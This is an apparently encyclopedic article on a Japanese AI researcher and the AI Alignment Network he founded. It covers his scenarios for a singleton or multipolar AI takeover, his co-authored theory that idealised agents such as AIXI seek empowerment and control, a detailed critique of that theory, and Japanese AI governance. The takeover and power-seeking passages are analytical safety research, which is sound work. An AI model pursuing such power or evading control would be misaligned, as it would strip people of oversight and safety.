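Language models, which learn to predict text, provide a measured example. Takahashi and Hayashi use the standard formula

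ℓ(C) = ℓ∞ + aC^(−α),

where ℓ is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each piece of text, C is the computing power used in training, ℓ∞ is the level that no amount of training can beat, and a and α are positive constants. The benefit of each additional unit of computation falls in proportion to C^(−α−1). For a logarithm it would fall more slowly, as 1/C. By this measure the returns are even worse than Takahashi claimed in 2018. However, a small gain in text prediction can make the difference between a model that fails at a task and one that succeeds, so bits per word are a poor measure of strategic advantage.

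Even true logarithmic returns would not rule out a dominant agent. In chess, the number of possible positions multiplies with every move ahead, so a large increase in computing power lets a program look only a few moves further. Those few moves are often enough to win. Takahashi reaches a stronger conclusion partly because his definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires an effective countermeasure to every possible move by opponents. Bostrom's requires only enough superiority to dominate the world, which an agent might achieve while still having weaknesses.

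Takahashi also assumes that inventions spread at a constant rate and that imbalances of power even out over time. Both assumptions favour the ecosystem scenario. He allows an exception, in which an agent gains a temporary lead by luck and makes it permanent before the others catch up. The faster AI improves relative to the spread of technology, the more important this exception becomes.

### The scenarios in 2026

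When Takahashi wrote the paper, he considered it unclear whether anyone could build a highly autonomous machine at a realistic cost. His 2026 talk contains some evidence against the upper-bound scenario. In it, he places Sakana AI's work on automating machine-learning research (2024) and Google's AI Co-scientist (2025) at level 4 of his autonomy scale, where a machine generates hypotheses in any form but people still plan the research and choose its purpose. He lists level 5 as a vision that companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have put forward.

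The amount of computation AGI would need is still uncertain. In the same talk, Takahashi uses three estimates from Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). The lowest, about 10²⁷ operations, is based on what one human brain computes in a lifetime. The middle one, 10³³, is based on the information in the human genome, and the highest, 10⁴¹, on the computation of all animal nervous systems over about 500 million years of evolution. He puts the most advanced AI of 2026 at about the lowest figure, a millionth of the middle one.

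Takahashi treated the second constraint, self-improvement, as an engineering problem whose difficulty depends on how modular the system is. If a system has ten parts with ten possible designs each, and every part affects every other, engineers have 10¹⁰ combinations to search. If they can improve each part separately, they have only 100 designs to test. In 2018 nobody knew whether human-level AI would be modular in this way. An AI that does machine-learning research, as Sakana AI's system is meant to, could in principle work on such parts one at a time, though that would still fall short of an AI redesigning itself as a whole.

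Other researchers have taken up the scenarios, particularly in Japan. Inoue's workshop paper *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026) traces the ecosystem scenario to a 2017 interview with Yamakawa and compares three of the four scenarios with Aristotle's types of government. A singleton corresponds to monarchy or tyranny, a multipolar world to aristocracy or oligarchy, and an ecosystem to well-ordered rule by the many or mob rule. Inoue considers the ecosystem the most desirable, because AI systems that depend on the network would have a reason to keep it stable.

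Under that argument, people are safe only as long as the AI systems need them. A network of machines could be stable without serving human interests. Takahashi does not recommend the ecosystem scenario in the paper, and he describes the ecosystem's behaviour as potentially unpredictable.

### AIXI, Self-AIXI and empowerment

The scenarios paper says little about what an advanced AI would want. Takahashi addressed this with Yusuke Hayashi of ALIGN in a paper for the AGI-25 conference in Reykjavik in August 2025. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, start from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates the weights as it observes the world, and then chooses the action

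a = arg max Q*(h, a),

where h is everything that has happened so far and Q* is the total future reward it expects if it takes action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. No real computer can run AIXI, because it would have to search through unlimited numbers of environments and plans.

AIXI's learning method also connects it with Takahashi's interest in automated science. AIXI uses Solomonoff induction, which favours the shortest programs that reproduce the data. In his 2026 talk, Takahashi describes this as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest adequate explanation is best. He also cites studies suggesting that training brings the Transformer, the design behind most language models, closer to Solomonoff induction. He concludes that nobody can rule out reaching AGI by scaling up current AI.

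In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI, which replaces much of the planning with learning. It predicts its own future behaviour and chooses the action that would be best if it then carried on as usual. Similarly, a chess player might choose a move by imagining their normal play afterwards, without calculating every continuation. Under suitable assumptions, the agent can improve its behaviour in this way until it performs as well as AIXI.

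Hayashi and Takahashi connect Self-AIXI with empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting states, or how much someone could learn about the actions from those states. An agent that can reliably reach any of four distinguishable rooms has log₂4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and one whose actions make no difference has zero. Empowerment is hard to compute exactly, so researchers often use an approximation called variational empowerment.

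In the paper this approximation has the form

E = I − D,

where E is variational empowerment, I is true empowerment and D is the total divergence between the best policy and the agent's current one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and D is zero when the two policies are the same. As Self-AIXI learns, D shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that the agent maximises empowerment, and that AIXI does too.

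Earlier work, including *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by Turner and colleagues, explained that agents seek power because control over resources helps them obtain reward later. Hayashi and Takahashi argue from their analysis that an agent can also seek control to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open, even when this brings no immediate reward. They warn that this could apply to an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity. Their paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

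### Does learning make the agent seek control?

The paper's central inference does not follow from its equations. When D reaches zero, E equals I, so the estimate of empowerment is exact, but I has not necessarily increased. This objection is based on the paper's own mathematics, not on a published critique.

Suppose an agent is in a hall with four open doors, where its true empowerment, I, is 2 bits. It has not yet learned the best policy, and D is 0.5 bits, so its variational empowerment, E, is 1.5 bits. The only reward is in a small cell that locks permanently behind anyone who enters, so the best policy is to go in. Once the agent has learned and followed that policy, D is zero, but I is also zero because nothing the agent does in the cell makes any difference. E has therefore fallen from 1.5 bits to zero even though the agent's policy has improved.

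The formula for D has a further problem. Empowerment depends on how well an observer could infer the agent's actions from their outcome. Hayashi and Takahashi replace the probability of the actions given their outcome with the best policy, which gives the probability of choosing an action before the outcome is known. This matters for AIXI because it always picks a best action. If its sequence of actions is certain in advance, an observer can learn nothing more about them from the outcome, so the mutual information under that policy is zero, even if the agent could have done many other things.

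It is also doubtful that the penalty for D belongs to Self-AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi describe it in their abstract as one of the framework's established terms, but later explain that the original version corresponds to setting the strength of the penalty, λ, to zero. They have therefore added the term that they interpret as a drive for empowerment. The term also compares the agent with a best policy that the agent does not yet know, and the appendix makes λ positive in one place and negative in another. When λ is positive, their rule favours actions that the best policy is less likely to take than the current policy is, which is the opposite of what they intend.

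Their example of power-seeking without extra reward is not decisive either. In it, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few, and both offer the same short-term reward. The agent prefers the first because it may discover valuable strategies there. But valuable strategies bring future reward, which AIXI already counts, so the older explanation is sufficient. An example that isolated a separate drive would need two regions with the same total reward, including everything the agent might gain from what it learns. AIXI would then be indifferent, and only an agent with an added bonus for control would prefer the first.

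Later work gives the general idea some support. *Active Inference* (2026) concerns a theory that Hayashi and Takahashi also draw on, in which agents act to make the world more predictable to themselves. In its account, such agents gain empowerment as they explore, even though nobody has made this a goal. However, the gain is in the control an agent believes it could have, which gets closer to the control actually available as the agent's beliefs become more accurate. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) analyze the connection between empowerment and states that offer broad access to future outcomes, which they say had been an open question. Hayashi and Takahashi had treated that connection as a natural consequence of learning.

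The paper also relies on AIXI as a standard of ideal intelligence, but this standard is weaker than it sounds. In his 2026 talk, Takahashi defines universal AI by Pareto optimality, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy meets this condition, even one that never does anything useful. They also showed that a bad choice of initial weights can make AIXI behave very badly. Lattimore and Hutter had proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, satisfies a strong requirement for eventually behaving optimally. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites this result in proposing an alternative. Conclusions about AIXI may therefore not apply to every highly capable agent.

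In their 2026 follow-up, Takahashi and Hayashi instead define empowerment as a capacity of the connection between an agent's body and its environment, and note that a particular policy may use only part of it. Under this definition, learning a better policy does not itself increase an agent's empowerment, although the agent may move to a place where it has more.

They use the new definition to measure efficiency in two ways, by how much control an agent can exert per joule of energy and by how much it learns about the structure of its environment per joule. In their worked example, a language model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) needs 0.45 fewer bits to encode each piece of text than one with 410 million. This saves 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion pieces of text. Training the larger model takes about 4.4 × 10⁹ more joules, so the gain is roughly 0.1 bits per joule, compared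 with the limit of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule set by Landauer's principle.

Such figures are comparable only if researchers count the same uses of energy. For example, copying information into blank memory can take almost no energy if they leave out the energy used to erase that memory beforehand. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), a paper on the thermodynamics of intelligence, includes the two measures among the advances its argument depends on.

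## Founding the AI Alignment Network and advising government

### Advising on AI principles

Takahashi advised the Japanese government on AI several years before ALIGN existed. In July 2017 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecommunications, published *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*. Takahashi says he took part as an expert. Yoichi Iida, a ministry official who also spoke at the 2024 forum in Yokohama, recalls in the OIST programme that Japan proposed international talks on AI principles in 2016, while chairing the G7.

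The draft lists nine principles, which are not legally binding, covering collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, support for users and accountability. Controllability comes closest to what researchers now call alignment. Under this principle, developers should test a system before release and check that people can monitor it, shut it down or disconnect it from networks. A committee produced the draft without crediting passages to individual experts, so there is no way to tell what Takahashi contributed.

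Takahashi also sat on the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' AI Network Society council. The ministry's membership lists for December 2024, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2024), and March 2025, *AI ネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025), both give his posts at RIKEN and Keio and describe him as ALIGN's representative director. The council had 36 members, including Yamakawa, a consumer representative and managers from the Japanese arms of Google, Microsoft and IBM. Takahashi also belonged to its smaller study group on AI governance. These seats gave him access to officials, but membership of such a large council is weak evidence of influence.

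### How ALIGN began

ALIGN's co-founder Ryota Kanai runs Araya, a Tokyo company that works on AI and neuroscience. In March 2023 Araya and Conjecture, a British AI safety company, held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. According to the announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, the two companies wanted to explain the problem of controlling AI to Japanese researchers and to introduce Western researchers to Japanese thinking about safety.

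The organisers planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 took part, with 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. They reported in their *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* that 91% of survey respondents would recommend the event, though Western participants found it less useful than Japanese ones did. By then, participants had set up a Slack channel with nearly 150 members, and Araya had hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time.

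Kanai is the documented link between this conference and ALIGN. The organisers expected people from RIKEN, Keio and WBAI but do not name Takahashi. A RIKEN event that weekend kept some RIKEN researchers away.

Takahashi's abstract for the June 2024 forum gives 2023 as ALIGN's founding date, but a slide from the same talk gives September 2024, which was then still two months away. The abstract is more likely to be right, since the slides contain other wrong dates, such as 2024 instead of 2014 for the founding of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. September 2023 would reconcile the two dates, but that is a guess. The slide might also refer to a public launch, because Takahashi was planning a flagship event for 9 September 2024. Kadoi, a participant in ALIGN's community, describes a symposium to celebrate ALIGN's establishment, where representatives of industry, government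 and academia said they wanted to work together.

In June 2024 Takahashi chaired the network, and the other directors were Yamakawa, Ippei Fujisawa of Araya and Yusuke Hayashi, Takahashi's later co-author. Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety in the United States, was an external adviser. Hayashi's *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New horizons in AI alignment", 2025) also lists David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British research funding agency, as an external adviser.

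### The case for alignment research in Japan

Takahashi presented ALIGN at a forum in Yokohama on 30 June 2024, between talks by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who warn about the risks of advanced AI. He had helped organise the forum, and ALIGN was one of its sponsors.

He argued that Japan had discussed AI governance early but had paid little attention to long-term risks. The government issued its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2019, after the 2017 draft. In 2023 Japan led the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 agreed on principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI, and in 2024 Japan opened an AI Safety Institute. Discussion in Japan had centred on problems such as bias, copyright, privacy and false information, while researchers abroad were also worried about uncontrollable AI and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. Non-profits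 working on these risks were multiplying in the United States, Britain and Canada, but few Japanese researchers worked on alignment.

Takahashi called this a missed opportunity because Japan is the only Asian member of the G7 and is prominent in international AI governance, because it has many researchers, and because global governance needs geographical and cultural diversity.

The point about diversity is the hardest to assess, because he does not specify in his slides what a Japanese perspective would add. The organisers of the 2023 conference had found the cultural difference partly an obstacle. They suggested that Japan is more optimistic about technology than the West, and that assumptions with Buddhist and Shinto roots lead people to expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, to be conscious and aligned by default. This is a sweeping generalisation from a few trips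 and one conference, but if it is even partly true, it helps explain why long-term risks got so little attention. It also means ALIGN has to persuade people that there is a problem before it can recruit them to work on it.

In a reply to the forum question *Why don’t we proceed with the discussion in Japanese and English*, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI Safety Tokyo guessed that abstract arguments for AI safety would never catch on in Japan and that advocates should put the same arguments in a concrete context. Takahashi describes the goal as a harmonious society, a framing that is at least more familiar in Japan than talk of controlling a hostile machine.

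### Alignment of models and of societies

In the talk, Takahashi narrowly defined alignment as making today's AI fit the collective intentions and values of its developers and users, while preventing harm and misuse. He considered this definition too narrow because AI is still developing and does not operate in isolation. He therefore divided the field along two lines, between existing and future AI and between individual models and society.

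| | Existing AI | Future AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | (a) Align today's AI with its developers' and users' collective intentions and values, and prevent harm and misuse | (c) Control more capable and autonomous AI, and align its behaviour with human values |
| **Society** | (b) Build a harmonious society as a complex system of humans and AI | (d) Build a harmonious society as a complex system of humans, AI and AGI |

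Work on models includes red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Work on society includes governance and the study of systems with many agents.

Some failures appear only at the level of society. Satoshi Kurihara, then president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, gave flash crashes as an example at the same forum. In a flash crash, automated trading drives a market down within minutes. Each program may be doing exactly what its owner wants, so testing the programs one at a time would not reveal the danger.

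But a scope this broad can blur the technical problem. A researcher working on (c) can design an experiment to test whether a system still follows instructions when its inputs suggest nobody is watching. There is no comparable test for a harmonious society, and people disagree about what harmony requires. Takahashi's map of the field also includes artificial life and artificial consciousness, and an organisation could work on both without making any AI system safer. He did not address this objection in the talk, but his scheme keeps the control of future AI as a separate goal, so others can judge progress on it independently.

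### ALIGN's research

Two projects that Takahashi presented in 2024 show the difference between the levels. Both were unpublished at the time, and Hayashi worked on both.

The first was about models. Its aim was to detect when a Transformer discovers a structure in its training data. It used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose error is within ε of the lowest possible. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

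V(ε) ≈ cε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. If a model has one parameter w and its error is w², the good settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the good settings cover a wider range and λ is 1/4. A lower λ means that more settings work almost equally well, so the model is in effect simpler. The project tracked λ at each step of training, and a change in it could mark the point at which the network picks up a new pattern. Hayashi acknowledges that working out the shape of the error exactly is difficult even for toy models.

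The other project, with Yamakawa, asked whether a system of humans, AI and superintelligent AI can be stable, and under what conditions. It used collective predictive coding, a theory by Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University, which treats communication as a process by which a group forms shared beliefs. The measure is variational free energy,

F = D(q(z) ‖ p(z|x)) − log p(x),

where x is what the group observes, z is the hidden state of the world and q(z) is the group's belief about it. D measures how far that belief is from the one the observations justify, and p(x) is the probability that the group's model gave to those observations. F is low when the group's beliefs are accurate and its model predicts well.

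A stable solution of this kind is not necessarily harmonious. If AI systems made every important decision and people correctly expected them to, F could be low even if people were badly off. To assess harmony, researchers would have to include human preferences in the model and decide whose count.

### Events, members and money

By mid-2024, ALIGN had also held webinars, a contest for scenarios of a future with superintelligence, and study groups on governance and on interpreting the inner workings of AI models. Takahashi announced an introductory alignment course for July 2024, which he called the first in Japanese. AI Safety Tokyo, which holds its own study group in English, refers Japanese speakers to ALIGN.

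AI Alignment Network's webinars were small. The event page for *#2 Tan Zhi Xuan on the pluralism in AI Alignment* lists 22 attendees. *ALIGN Webinar #13 with Allison Duettmann* (2025) had 35 and *ALIGN Webinar #14 with Vanessa Kosoy* had 61, though three events with different speakers are too few to show a trend. In his Yokohama talk, Takahashi quoted Tan's definition of alignment as the project of building systems that "robustly act in our collective interests".

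Takahashi counted about 100 active members in ALIGN's Slack workspace in June 2024, and Hayashi counted more than 290 community members a year later. The community probably grew, but by less than the difference between these figures, because the first excludes inactive members.

*Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, Koskinen's 2026 survey of the field, lists ALIGN with six board members, a budget of about zero and monthly panel talks as its main activity. Koskinen estimates that all the Japanese groups surveyed, apart from the government's institute, had only 2.5 full-time paid posts between them. These estimates come from an interested party, since Koskinen is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo and wrote the survey to attract funders.

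The lack of money weakens an argument that Hayashi made in 2025. Hayashi accepted that Japan was not in the race to build AGI, but pointed out that outsiders can still contribute to alignment. OpenAI had used research by outside bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute in its safety testing. Those bodies have paid staff, whereas ALIGN depends mainly on people with other jobs.

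### The 18-month objective

In June 2024 Takahashi gave ALIGN the near-term objective of making alignment and safety "a normal part of public discussion, research, and policy consideration in Japan" within a year and a half, or by about the end of 2025. He did not say how he would measure success.

The evidence is most favourable for research. Koskinen counted about 80 events related to AI safety in Japan in the year before the survey. At the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2026 conference, the session *AI and Society* (2026) included a talk by Yamakawa, who listed ALIGN as an affiliation, and one by Misaki Inoue on ethics among superintelligences. But the society's AGI group is older than ALIGN, so ALIGN did not start this discussion. Koskinen also found that most of the roughly 60 researchers counted outside government were unpaid, which is not normal for a research field.

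Safety became a routine part of policy mainly for existing AI. In *JAI-Trust*, Sekine (関根, 2026) describes a project to build shared safety tests for language models. About 60 people attended its first meeting in autumn 2025, and Japan's AI Safety Institute took it over in fiscal 2026. The project is type (a) in Takahashi's scheme. According to Koskinen, the institute had a budget of $56 million, but groups working on existential risk received none of it. Koskinen blames this on officials prioritizing AI investment and on payment rules that make small grants difficult.

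Koskinen also wrote that politicians and the public had hardly heard of AI risks, particularly existential ones. The survey cites no opinion poll for this, and a fundraiser has reason to stress the need. Some coverage did reach a general audience. In October 2026, News On Japan's *Rapid AI Advances Raise Questions Over Safety* reported concern that safety measures might not keep pace with AI that could improve itself. AI had advanced so quickly by then that such coverage would probably have appeared without ALIGN.

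ALIGN seems to have missed its objective for long-term risks, which Takahashi had said Japan neglected. If politicians still knew little about these risks in 2026, the subject was not a normal part of policy by the end of 2025.

### The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter

On 1 January 2026 ALIGN gained a new division, the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, with Yamakawa as its chair. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, Yamakawa (2026) traces the chapter to a personal manifesto from June 2025. Its central claim is that humanity's most promising future is one where humans and AIs live in symbiosis, protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophic risks. More than 170 people had signed the manifesto by the time Yamakawa announced the first of a series of public discussions in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*.

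The chapter builds on earlier work by ALIGN's directors. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) proposed studying how humanity could survive and do well even if it cannot control a superintelligence. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) added the hypothesis that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions.

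The case for such research is that control might fail, and people would then be better off having prepared. But it is hard to explain why a much more powerful AI would keep its side of the arrangement. HiroHamada (2026), in *共生概念の整理と AIアライメントの構想* ("Sorting out concepts of symbiosis, and a plan for AI alignment"), warns that people confuse three meanings of symbiosis: between species, between human cultures, and between people and their tools. In nature, symbiosis can turn into parasitism. Fungi on plant roots supply phosphorus, but when the soil is already rich in it, the plant gains less and the fungi become more like parasites. Partnerships between species last when each side can detect and punish cheating.

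The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes a session on a similar safeguard, "AI immune systems", a distributed response to AI systems that deviate from acceptable behaviour. This defence could work against one system among many of similar strength, but it would be much less useful against one stronger than all the others combined, which is the case that most worries people who fear losing control.

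The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter is small. It lists Yamakawa and the company Bitgrit as its founding supporters and collects its own donations through ALIGN.

Takahashi's connection with it is mainly institutional. He chairs the organisation that hosts it, and in 2024 he included Yamakawa's post-singularity symbiosis proposal among ALIGN's projects. Hayashi presented the 2025 paper on empowerment, which Takahashi co-wrote, at the second dialogue. But no affiliation on the chapter's council list matches Takahashi's, and none of these links shows that he shares Yamakawa's views. His 2024 scheme keeps control of future AI as a goal, while Yamakawa's programme prepares for the possibility that nobody can control it.

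Takahashi appears as head of ALIGN in both the ministry's March 2025 list and Hayashi's June 2025 slides. In 2026 he has publicly spoken and written mostly about what advanced AI could do and what limits it, including in the May talk on AI-robot-driven science and the paper on the thermodynamics of intelligence.
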